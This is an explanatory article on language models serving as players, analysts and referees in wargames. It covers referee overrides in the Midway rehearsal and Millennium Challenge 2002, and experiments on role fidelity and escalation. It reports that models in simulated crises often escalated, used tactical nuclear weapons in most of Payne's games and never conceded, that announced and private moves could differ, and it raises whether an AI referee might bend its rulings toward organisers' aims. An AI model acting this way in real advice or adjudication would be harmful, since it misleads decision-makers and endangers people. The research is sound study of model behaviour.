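# AI agents as players, analysts and referees in wargames

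## Cells, turns and referees in a wargame

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis, without moving real forces. Players study a situation and write down what they would do, and a referee tells them what happened as a result. Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres. The chief of the Prussian general staff introduced the idea to his army, and other countries soon copied it.

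Organisers have recently begun to give language models (AI systems that produce text from a prompt) roles that people used to fill. A model may play the enemy, speak for a neutral government, advise the players or act as referee. These roles differ greatly in their power over the game, and the referee has the most.

### What the game is for

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* broadly divides wargames into learning games, which give players practice in making decisions, and analytic games, which give a sponsor information about the decisions players make.

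A British game of 1905 is an example of an analytic wargame. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing through a war between Germany and France in which the British Army had to cross the Channel. The Admiralty had expected to have 42 ships and to complete the crossing in seven days. In the game, only 22 transports were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with prompting new mobilisation and cross-Channel plans.

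NATO's definition of a wargame requires human players because the value lies in their choices. If an automated system makes the decisions, NATO Allied Command Transformation classes the event as computer-assisted analysis, not a wargame. A game between a human team and a software opponent still qualifies, but a run in which language models play every side does not, even if it is informative. No two wargames come out alike, and although a wargame can show possible outcomes, it cannot show how likely they are.

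### The cells

A cell is a group or program that fills one role in the exercise. Blue is the side that the organisers want to train or study, and Red is its adversary. How freely Red plays depends on the game's design. *War Gamers' Handbook*, Burns's manual for US Naval War College staff, describes two-sided games, in which a Red cell makes its own decisions, and one-sided games, in which the organisers supply the opposition from a script. In a "1½-sided" game, the organisers make up Red's actions as they go to force hard choices on Blue. A language model could play Red in any of these games, but nobody can judge how well it does so without knowing which kind of Red the organisers wanted.

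Green is the colour with the least fixed meaning. For Burns it usually means a neutral third party or an ally of Blue. More loosely, it covers any third party, including civilians. NATO Allied Command Transformation prefers plain names such as "Country X" to colours, because countries use the colours differently and a single red label can lump together factions with separate aims. Connections UK's *Ammo Dump*, a reading list for practitioners, includes separate Australian, Polish, French and German handbooks from 2022 to 2024, alongside NATO's from 2023, so there are many national traditions that could conflict. A green cell's briefing therefore has to state whom the cell represents, since an ally and a neutral would react quite differently to the same move.

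The word "analyst" covers two jobs. The analysts described in the handbooks decide beforehand what data the game must produce, take notes while the players deliberate, and write up the findings. Under NATO's guidance, players should hardly notice the analysts, who must not try to influence decisions. A language model in an analyst cell may instead advise the players during the game. This is acceptable if the model works as part of Blue's own staff, but awkward if the same model also reports to the organisers.

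The control cell runs the exercise. It includes the game director and the referee, whom the handbooks call an adjudicator or umpire. White is the usual colour for the referee and for the players' superior headquarters and subordinate units, so many people call the whole control cell the "white cell".

*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, was an early proposal to fill some of these seats with software. Benjamin Jensen and two co-authors wanted military students to plan alongside an AI coalition partner and fight an AI adversary that follows enemy doctrine, mainly because good human players are expensive and busy. They also wanted AI to write many different opening scenarios, because a game that starts with one side already committed to war leaves the players little to decide. They reported no trial of either idea.

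### One turn

In an invented crisis, Red has massed troops on a neighbour's border. Blue, the neighbour's ally, has four frigates near Red's only fuel port. Green is a neutral country whose ships carry grain to the same port.

The turn opens with a briefing in which control gives each cell the scenario, a problem and a task. In a closed game, each cell learns only what it would know in reality, while control keeps the "ground truth", meaning the actual state of all forces. In an open game, every cell sees everything. Suppose this game is closed, and Blue knows that tankers are coming but only Red knows that they will sail at night.

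Each cell then decides on its move. Blue's players argue for an hour and fill in a move sheet, which records the action, the reasons for it and the outcome they hope for. They order their forces to turn back every tanker, let food ships pass and not fire first, because they want to starve Red's army of fuel without starting a war. Red and Green fill in their own sheets. The referee compares the sheets and rules on what each move achieves. Control updates the ground truth, tells each cell the part it would see, and starts the next turn, perhaps moving the game clock forward a week.

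Each of these steps can be done in written text, so a language model can take part in any of them. The inputs and outputs that Burns lists for a human cell carry over to a model roughly as follows. This mapping is illustrative and does not describe any one system.

| Step | Seat | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Control | Scenario, ground truth, list of what each side could know | A separate briefing for each cell |
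| Moves | Blue, Red or Green | A persona (a written character with aims and limits), the cell's briefing, the task | A move sheet with action, reasons and intended outcome |
| Moves | Analyst, as adviser | Blue's briefing and Blue's draft move | Options, risks and objections, but no orders |
| Ruling | Referee | All the move sheets, ground truth, any rules or odds | A result for each move, with the reason |
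| Updated situation | Control | The old ground truth and the rulings | A new ground truth, and each cell's view of it |
| Next turn | Any player cell | Persona, record of earlier turns, new briefing | The next move sheet |
| After play | Analyst, as observer | Move sheets, rulings, notes, the sponsor's questions | Findings, with the moves that support them |

The record of earlier turns matters more for a language model than for a human player, who can remember last turn's order. The model works from what the software puts in its prompt, so it can't take account of an order that has dropped out of the record. The software also has to keep the prompts for different roles separate. In a system that uses models for both players and referee, as Snow Globe does, a Red model with access to the referee's prompt would also have the positions of Blue's frigates.

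### How referees reach a ruling

Burns sorts adjudication methods by how much judgement they allow. In rigid adjudication, predetermined rules, data and procedures decide the result, as in chess. In free adjudication, the referee relies on professional judgement and experience, much like the judge of an art show. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result, which the lead adjudicator may then modify or overrule.

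For the blockade, a rigid referee would look up four frigates against night traffic in a table and announce that they stop 40% of the tankers. A semi-rigid referee might start from the same figure and raise it to 60% because the port has only one deep channel. A free referee, say a retired naval officer, would use their own judgement and answer "most of them". (These numbers are invented too.) Rigid rules leave less room for the referee's bias but work badly when a player makes a move that nobody foresaw. Free adjudication is simpler and more flexible, and the Naval War College uses it often because its operational and strategic games depend more on expert judgement than on rule sets.

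NATO Allied Command Transformation places games on a scale instead of using the three-way division. Computer simulations and mathematical tables are at the rigid end, while expert panels, matrix games and seminar discussions are towards the other. The command's only firm requirement is that the players and the people who use the results find the method credible.

Adjudication methods also differ in whether the players take part. In closed adjudication, the referees work out the results without the players. In open adjudication, the opposing cells meet in a session that resembles a guided discussion, and the players determine the results. The term "closed game" describes what each cell knows, not how results are decided. A closed game fits poorly with open adjudication, because Red could hardly argue about its night convoy without revealing it.

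A language model that decides outcomes from its own reading of the move sheets is using free adjudication, whatever software surrounds it. For rigid adjudication, the software would have to take the outcome from a table, and the model would only report it. Experiments can measure how much the choice of method changes the results.

In a matrix game, a player states an action and gives reasons why it should succeed, and the other players give reasons why it should not. Blue might argue that its frigates will stop the tankers because the channel is narrow and the crews have practised boarding. Red might reply that its captains know the coast and will sail in the dark. The players then agree on a probability of success, and a die roll or a simple table can decide the outcome. In NATO's description, this consensus is what defines a matrix game. If a language model listens to the arguments and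 sets the odds by itself, the game reverts to free adjudication, with a die roll added.

### Four things a referee can do to a decision

A referee ordinarily rules on what happens when players' orders are carried out. Suppose Blue orders a blockade. The referee may rule that it failed because the tankers hug the coast at night and slip past the frigates, so Red keeps most of its fuel. Blue may dislike the ruling, but the referee has left its decision in place. The frigates sailed as Blue ordered, and the players now have to deal with the result.

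Or the referee may decide that Blue's government would never authorise a blockade, forbid the move and tell the players to choose again. Nobody then finds out what the blockade would have done, and the referee has decided what Blue would dare to do, which was the players' job.

A rewritten order is harder to spot. The referee takes "blockade" in its usual sense, closes the port to all shipping, and rules that the frigates turned back Green's grain ships. Green protests, and Blue's players get the blame for an order they took care not to give. Such mistakes can happen whenever someone translates what the players want into the game's mechanics. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends that a facilitator do this where the rules are complicated, and a language model that referees moves written in free text does it every time.

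A referee can reverse an order after it has taken effect. For example, a blockade might take hold in the second turn, but the third turn's briefing puts the frigates back in their home port, though no player recalled them. A human referee might do this on purpose because the blockade was spoiling the scenario, while a model might do it by accident if the order was no longer in its record of play.

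Forbidding, rewriting or reversing a player's decision is an override, but ruling that a permitted move failed is not. When the lead adjudicator "overrules" an outcome in semi-rigid adjudication, that isn't an override either, because it changes the result the rules gave and leaves the player's decision alone. Some overrides are justified. If Blue ordered out six frigates when it had four, somebody would have to stop it. NATO's guidance lets organisers keep decisions within the rules of the game, but otherwise states, "Only players get to make decisions in the wargame!"

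A referee who would rule every blockade a failure, whatever ships Blue sent, has in effect forbidden blockades while appearing to judge each one. A single ruling will not reveal this, but the referee's written reasons might. NATO Allied Command Transformation treats recording the reasoning behind results as critical to every wargame.

### Stalls and distortions

A stall is a halt or delay in play that lasts until someone settles a ruling or a dispute. For example, Blue objects to the ruling about the grain ships, the referee reopens it, the other cells sit idle until after lunch, and there is no time left for the last turn. A planned pause is not a stall. Burns expects designers to find something useful for players to do while they wait for results, and NATO's handbook mentions working out long rulings overnight. The handbook also advises having a fallback, such as manual tables or an expert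 on call, in case a simulation runs slowly or fails.

A distortion is a change in an exercise's apparent findings caused by the referee or the software rather than by the players' decisions. Suppose nobody corrects the misreading of Blue's order, and the final report includes the conclusion that stopping only tankers turns neutral countries against Blue. Blue's players never tested that policy, because the referee treated Blue as stopping grain too.

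Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the problem goes beyond occasional mistakes. He writes that organisers assume adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are in fact dominant players. He thinks the common methods become unreliable on novel problems such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, where there is little experience or data. He also faults designers for making the players' decisions the game's main output, which is close to the opposite of NATO's advice. He has a point, at least for games of more than one turn, because everything Blue decides from the second turn onwards is partly a response to the referee's rulings in the first.

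## Overruled players and programmed opponents before language models

Organisers changed referees' rulings and programmed computers to play the enemy decades before language models existed. The most famous changed ruling dates from 1942, when the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway. In the version told in the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002), several Japanese carriers sank in the game, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to spare the pride of the officers who had planned the battle. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle.

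Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two Japanese naval officers who published a history of the battle in the 1950s, told the story differently. In their account, an umpire threw dice for an attack by American bombers based on Midway and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking two carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, overruled him and cut the hits to three and the losses to one carrier. That carrier then reappeared in the next stage of the campaign. In the other version, the umpires gave way without being told to.

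Historians treat the story with some caution because later research found serious errors in Fuchida's account of the battle itself. They also disagree about how much Ugaki did wrong. Nine hits was a lucky roll, and in the real battle the bombers from Midway hit no carriers (dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage), so Ugaki may have been correcting an improbable result. Bringing a sunken ship back for the next stage is much harder to defend. In both cases he changed the results of the players' orders without overriding their decisions.

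### Millennium Challenge 2002

The evidence is far better for Millennium Challenge 2002, in which a referee did both. US Joint Forces Command, which developed and tested new ways for the services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002 at a cost of $250 million. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the purpose as assessing whether a joint headquarters could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for winning wars quickly. More than 13,500 people took part, some commanding simulated forces and others moving real ones. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, adopts a definition of a war game that excludes the activities of actual forces. By that definition Millennium Challenge was only partly a war game, and much of the trouble came from the use of real forces.

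Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, gives the fullest account in *Millennium Challenge*. General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead a Red team of 90 against a Blue team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. The scenario was set in 2007. Another retired general, Gary Luck, led the control cell.

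Van Riper already distrusted the command's referees. In a game the year before, they had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The referees had assumed that the United States would have sensors able to find them by the time in which the game was set. Joint Forces Command later told Congress that the game had supported its new concepts. When Van Riper complained, he was promised that the next game would be honest free play, in which Red could act as it liked. Just before that game began, Kernan said publicly that Red could win.

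Van Riper's own report stayed secret for 22 years. Nate Jones requested it in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, a research group that presses for the release of government records. According to the Archive (2024), five agencies reviewed his request, and the Pentagon released a partly blacked-out copy 11 years after he made it.

Van Riper (2002) explains in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* why Red attacked first. Blue had moved large forces into the Gulf and issued eight demands with a deadline of 27 July. Red's commander had tried twice to open talks. On 26 July he held a rehearsal over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and Blue didn't react. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfield towers signalled to aircraft with lights so that Blue had no radio traffic to intercept.

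Red then fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. The volume of fire overwhelmed the radar system that Blue's ships used to track and intercept missiles. By Zenko's count, Red sank 19 ships, including the carrier. Van Riper remembered this taking five or perhaps ten minutes.

Control ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had examined the same attack and found far heavier losses. He later took one cruiser off his list of losses because the models had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Van Riper wrote that control based its figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". He added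 that similar gaps between the models' results and control's rulings persisted for air and land forces throughout the exercise.

### Two reasons for refloating a fleet

The organisers had two different reasons for putting the ships back. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that an adjudicator held the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. Kernan told Zenko that he ordered the ships refloated because he had a landing to carry out, and troops were waiting for it at Fort Bragg, Fort Irwin and off San Diego. If the adjudicator was right, the original result was false, but Kernan's reason would apply even if the result was accurate.

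The adjudicator's view has some merit. At a Pentagon briefing that September, Kernan and Cash described two faults in the simulation (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The real ships had to keep to approved training lanes close to the American coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match. This put the simulated fleet within sight of Red's shore, when the navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The programmers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because these kept attacking civilian aircraft and shipping. The naval expert's correction dealt only with missiles launched from aircraft, not with the fleet's position. The figure of nineteen ships is therefore probably too high, but if Van Riper described control's method correctly, the figure of four was not an estimate of the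 damage.

Kernan's practical reason is stronger. He had about 17 days for the whole event and the transport aircraft for 36 hours, and he couldn't land troops once the fleet had been sunk. That justifies a restart but not recording light losses, since control could have recorded the defeat, announced a reset and begun again with a new fleet.

The organisers still learned from the defeat. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, could see both sides' plans and knew that Red was about to strike, so he watched to see whether Blue's staff would notice. They were using "operational net assessment", a method of combining intelligence from many agencies to predict an enemy's behaviour, but they did not realise that an attack was coming. Bell had sensed it, which Cash attributed to Bell's conversations with other commanders. Cash concluded that the method had failed at this point, and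 that finding stood even after the ships were refloated.

### Control takes over Red

Control did much more to Red than change the result of one battle. The table lists some of its other interventions, taken from Van Riper's report and Zenko's interviews. It also gives the explanation Red received for each, or the one the circumstances suggest.

| What Red did or wanted to do | What control did | Reason |
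|---|---|---|
| Lay mines and attack ships while Blue was deploying, before formal play began | Forbade it | Blue could not revise its plans during that interval |
| Have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft | Forbade it | Blue's deployment schedule ran on a computer with too little free memory to change it |
| Attack at night | Forbade Red to start a fight, and from 29 July allowed Blue to | Blue lacked the staff to play around the clock |
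| Shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops | Forbade it | Blue had a live landing to complete |
| Keep its air defences hidden | Had them exposed so that Blue could destroy them | Blue had not cleared the way for its landing |
| Defend four disputed islands | Scripted a surrender on two | Blue did not have enough forces to take all four |

The first four overrides are forbidden moves and the last two are rewritten moves. The night rule is the easiest to defend, because any exercise may set playing hours and Zenko describes the rule as binding on both sides. But control revised it twice in two days, and the second version favoured Blue.

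From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. One order was for Red to leave its radars and missile sites switched on while Blue struck them. Before the landing, control would turn off any that survived. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders. He gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

The dispute over chemical weapons shows how an organiser can use a role to overrule the person playing it. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying this didn't fit the "persona" of the general Van Riper was playing. Van Riper objected that his written persona was clearly willing to use chemical weapons against an invasion. When Red's chief of staff asked again on 1 August, control answered this time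 that the exercise was classified only as secret and that Blue's response would involve more highly classified material.

Kernan also said at the September briefing that real commanders would have waited for the chemicals to clear or landed somewhere else, but that his transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. This third reason is easily the most convincing, and it has nothing to do with the character of Red's general. Kernan also complained that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". If so, Red was exploiting the organisers' timetable as much as Blue's weaknesses, which would be a fair objection. But the complaint is hard to reconcile with Kernan's claim at the same briefing that Van Riper didn't understand the restrictions because he was not privy to the timetable.

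### What the interventions did to the findings

Some of the scripting could have produced false findings about the methods under test, by crediting Blue's intelligence with information that control had supplied. On 1 August Bell cited a planned special forces raid as a sign that operational net assessment worked. Van Riper wrote that control's special operations cell had given Blue the intelligence for the plan directly, and that staff later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. Blue also spent several days searching for Red's general with its simulated sensors and could not find him. From 5 August control scripted his location each day, until Blue killed him on schedule on 9 August.

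Van Riper is a partisan witness, and he called his own evaluations subjective. He also had a limited view of the other side. He criticised Blue for conducting almost no information operations, such as leaflets and broadcasts, but control staff later told him that Blue had conducted many and that the materials had never reached Red. He used the word "rigged" in the press, but his report graded each problem by its effect on the assessment and rated several as minor, including news coverage that favoured Blue. He accepted the event as a training exercise but not as a test of the concepts.

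Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, but the command's own 752-page final report, which took about a decade to reach the public, supports Van Riper on the main point. In a passage that Zenko quotes, the command acknowledged that it had constrained Red until the end state was scripted, and added, "This scripting ensured a blue team operational victory". It also acknowledged that the early rule changes might have given Blue an advantage. These admissions are the best evidence in the case because the organisers had every reason to avoid them. In the same report, the command called the experiment a major milestone and, according to Jones, rated the loss of an entire carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

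People who teach wargaming have mostly sided with Van Riper. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) describes Millennium Challenge as a standard example of how not to design or run a game, though Anderson was a member of the Red team. Zenko is kinder to the organisers. He thinks Congress's demands made some of the failures unavoidable, and that the event was useful because it exposed the weakness of the concepts. Slate also pointed out that scripted games are quite normal. The organisers' mistake was to promise free play, run a scripted game from about the sixth day, and then claim that the results had tested their ideas. Kernan conceded part of this in September, when he said he wished he had never used the term "free play".

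### Was the referee the dominant player?

Downes-Martin claims that dominant referees have more influence over a game than the players do, and that they are not neutral. Millennium Challenge strongly supports the first claim. Red made the most effective move of the exercise, and one ruling undid most of it. Once control began positioning Red's forces, Van Riper's decisions hardly mattered.

The Midway rehearsal fits Downes-Martin's argument less well. In Fuchida and Okumiya's version, the umpire had too little power to uphold a ruling that an admiral disliked. In the Naval Institute's version, the umpires reversed themselves out of deference. Kernan likewise told the control cell to refloat the ships. The dominant player in these games was the person who could instruct the referee, or whom the referee was afraid to disappoint. The argument still holds if "referee" includes that person. The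 broader definition matters because a game can be biased even when the organiser chooses a fair umpire.

Control in Millennium Challenge had aims, as a player does, but it need not have wanted Blue to win. Kernan wanted to complete a landing on fixed dates and observe how headquarters planned it. The landing could take place only if Blue's fleet stayed afloat and Red's defences were down. Everything control did to protect the schedule therefore helped Blue, whether or not anyone cared who won. An organiser who checked the referees only for favouritism could easily miss this effect.

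The case partly supports and partly counts against Downes-Martin's complaint about treating players' decisions as the main output. Cash's best finding was that Blue's staff made no decision to prepare for an attack that was coming. That finding is sound because it concerns what happened before control ruled on anything. Blue's later decisions are much weaker evidence. Van Riper wrote that after 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think and adapt. Blue's choices after that date show how a staff behaves when the referee controls both the enemy and the setting, which could be useful for training but is little evidence of what would happen in a war.

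Millennium Challenge also bears out Downes-Martin's warning about novel problems. The organisers linked 42 simulation programs built by different services and used them to predict a war five years away. Some of Blue's weapons barely existed, and nobody had the experience to judge when to disbelieve the models' precise results. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than it could have owned even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He advised readers to draw no conclusions from the success of Blue's missile defences.

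### Programmed opponents at RAND

Writing decisions down as rules is one way to restrain both referees and players. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) traces this choice to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. Two RAND divisions built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". In the mathematicians' quantitative version, players chose from set moves and the rules fixed the consequences. In the social scientists' version, players described in words whatever they would do, and a moderator decided the outcome when the next move depended on it.

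Computers could play the first kind of game long before they could play the second. In the 1980s RAND developed the RAND Strategy Assessment System, which people could play against software or leave to run on its own. Its automated players were expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. The Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet side and the Blue Agent for the American side. A Green Agent decided how third countries would respond, for example whether an ally would allow foreign aircraft to use its bases. A separate combat model, the Force Agent, moved the forces and calculated losses.

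Each turn in such a system begins with the state of the world, including where each army stands and which countries have joined the war. Each agent compares that state with its rules. An invented rule for Blue might read: "If Red has crossed the border, the ally has asked for help, and reinforcements need more than three days, send aircraft first." The combat model calculates the result and updates the state, which the agents then check again. This is rigid adjudication, in which a calculation does the referee's job.

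RAND's analysts also wrote several versions of each superpower's leadership, nicknamed "Sams" and "Ivans". One Ivan might be more willing to take risks than another, or quicker to believe that the Americans would back down. These were precursors of the personas that organisers now give to language models, except that programmers had to write each trait as rules. An analyst could change the Ivan, keep everything else the same and see whether the war went differently. If a result looked strange, the analyst could find the rule that had produced it.

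Millennium Challenge would have benefited from this kind of inspection. To object that a Red Agent's move was out of character, someone would have had to point to a rule or change one. But a rule-based player can make only the moves its rules provide for. A programmed Red would have sent explosive speedboats against a carrier group only if somebody had already thought of the attack and written it into the rules, and the attack was valuable because Blue's staff had not thought of it.

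Rules also give the referee's power to whoever writes them. They decide, for example, how many missiles a ship can stop, and that decision then applies in every run. In Millennium Challenge, the software's handling of live ships put the simulated fleet near Red's coast. No official chose that position, and Kernan noticed it only when Red attacked. A mistake in a combat model is easier to find than a mistake in an umpire's judgement, but it may affect hundreds of games before anyone checks.

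Unlike earlier programmed opponents, language models can answer a move that nobody anticipated, so they can play the social scientists' kind of game. But organisers no longer have a list of rules, so an analyst who wants to know why Red attacked can read what the model wrote but can't look up the rule behind the decision. Runs of the same scenario also differ in Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen's software for running games with language models, because it deliberately randomises its output.

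The older cases are poor evidence of how often referees overrule players. The Midway game became famous because the battle went so badly for Japan, and Millennium Challenge because Van Riper, the losing commander, complained and someone leaked his email to the *Army Times*. If he had quietly accepted the rulings, the 2002 game might have been remembered as a success for Blue, as the 2001 game was. The reasons for the interventions also don't fully apply to software. Ugaki had a plan to protect, and Kernan had aircraft for only 36 hours. A language model acting as referee has no career or timetable of its own, but its prompt may include what the organisers want to happen. Experiments are needed to test whether it would bend its rulings to suit them.

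## Experiments on whether language models play their assigned roles

Researchers can't trace a language model's move to a written rule the way RAND's analysts could with their programmed players, so they run the same crisis many times, change one input and see whether the moves change. The results are evidence about role fidelity, which is how closely a player's behavior matches that of the actor it represents.

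Most of these experiments measure escalation, such as a step from protests to force or from conventional to nuclear weapons. Escalation is easy to count, but it measures only indirectly how faithfully a model plays its role. A model can escalate too little for a reckless dictator or too much for a cautious president, and both failures are equally bad.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), in which models ran invented nations, set the expectation for much of this work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

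### Human experts and simulated teams

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis scenario to national security experts and to language models. The early version of the paper covered 107 experts in 21 teams, and the latest covers 214 experts in 48 teams.

Each team plays a committee of deputy cabinet officials advising the American president. The game is set in 2026, when Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, the team recommends rules for opening fire, including whether to switch on a new AI defence system that can pick targets and shoot by itself. Some teams read that the system judges threats correctly 95 to 99% of the time, and others read 70 to 85%. The crew's training also varies. By the second move, the president has used the system, whatever the team advised, and it has killed Chinese militiamen.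 China either calls for calm or moves to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and the team chooses a response. The two moves offer 21 possible actions. The team's choices in the first move don't change how the second begins, so no referee's ruling can affect the comparison.

To simulate a team, a single model received the same briefing, along with descriptions of six players based on the experts' answers to a survey. The researchers prompted it to imitate human players as accurately as possible. For each move, it wrote about 1,050 words of discussion and then filled in the team's answers. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the prompt. The experts and the models never played against each other.

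The models chose many of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer models matched the experts on fewer actions. The difference was not statistically significant for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. China's behaviour affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no clear effect. GPT-3.5 also reacted to the training.

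In the early version, Lamparth and colleagues counted 13 matches for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. The number of matches rose when they added more human teams, even though a larger sample should make real differences easier to detect. Some of the early differences may therefore have been specific to the first 21 teams.

The remaining differences matter more than you would expect from their number, because an exercise could easily get the overall pattern right and still go wrong if Red made one unusual choice, such as starting a draft. All three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI system choose targets while a human decided when to fire. After the misfire, all three were more likely to increase defence production. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to call up reservists or start a draft, and GPT-4o to use special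 operations.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested the effect of the president's instructions, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these instructions, though a human reader might take them as a call for restraint. GPT-4 fired no more often, but became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire. The models may have given most weight to protecting lives because it came first.

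The study measures overall aggression by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones, using labels that the researchers admit are subjective. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory, while gathering foreign intelligence and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" both count as aggressive. A team can therefore score as aggressive without doing anything an opponent would regard as an attack.

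### Harmony among pacifists and sociopaths

The simulated discussions were worse than the decisions. Each imaginary player usually spoke once, gave a preferred option with a few arguments, and hardly responded to anyone else. The players rarely disagreed, except briefly about the AI weapon's accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when the prompt stressed that players had to reach agreement through discussion. In one GPT-3.5 game, the players promised to return to some options later and never did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions, and the researchers expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

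One model wrote all six parts in a single text, so the result is little evidence of how six separate models, each with its own briefing and persona, would behave. But it is a reason not to treat a simulated staff meeting as evidence of how a real staff would argue. The models chose less aggressive actions when the researchers asked for a team's choices without any discussion. With discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression, GPT-4o exceeded it, and all three chose too many actions.

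In the most direct test of personas, Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist", then every member as an "aggressive sociopath". The choices did not differ significantly in either move for any of the three models. Less extreme details, such as age, gender and profession, made no significant difference either. The study's other comparisons had margins of error of roughly 5 to 16 percentage points, so this test could have missed a small effect, but it is unlikely to have missed a difference as large as one would expect between pacifists and sociopaths.

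A team of six strict pacifists should surely have chosen the option "Hold fire at all costs" more often than a team of sociopaths, even though the simulated players were officials with a president's orders and a pacifist in that job might keep his objections to himself. If an organiser using these three models had rewritten Red's character, as RAND did with its "Ivans", the change might not have affected Red's decisions.

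### Changing the country in newer models

GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the pacifist result may not hold for later models. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They kept the scenario the same and varied the country that the model was advising. This was a minimal description of a role, with no written persona.

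The escalation part of the test has 76 scenarios, each with five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model answered every prompt five times, with the options reshuffled each time. Seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea, so the country's name alone was enough to change their advice. It is unclear whether this is role fidelity, since the models could be reflecting North Korea's strategy or only its reputation. Jensen and colleagues say their design cannot show whether such differences are strategically appropriate.

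The answers also varied by model. ERNIE, a Chinese model, chose one of the nuclear options in 8% of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, in 23%. Gemini had the highest rates of both no escalation (58%) and actual nuclear use (1.9%). Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. If a software cell makes one odd move, the organiser should rerun the turn before looking for a flaw in the persona.

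### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash full personas. In each game, models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers facing each other in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

President Alpha is young, cautious and deliberative, with a moderate tolerance for risk and more nuclear weapons than his rival. Premier Beta is unpredictable and dramatic, takes large risks and has the bigger army. In each turn, a model assesses the situation, itself and its opponent. It then forecasts the opponent's next action, announces an intention and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the announced one. Both sides move at once, choosing from 30 options that range from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Formulas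 determine the result, a method called rigid adjudication, so no referee has to judge whether a move is plausible.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game between GPT-5.2 and itself, in which neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. Models threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76% of games. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

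Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. The other two cases happened when a feature that simulates accidents randomly replaced GPT-5.2's nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Payne's figures for strategic war include these accidents, so the 95% may also include strikes that no model ordered.

Payne's count of games with tactical nuclear use may also include a few that qualify because of a threat alone, if he counted everything at or above his threshold of 450. An actual tactical strike has a value of 450 on the ladder, while a threat to destroy cities has a value of 850. He mentions three cases in which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even so, the models plainly crossed the nuclear line often.

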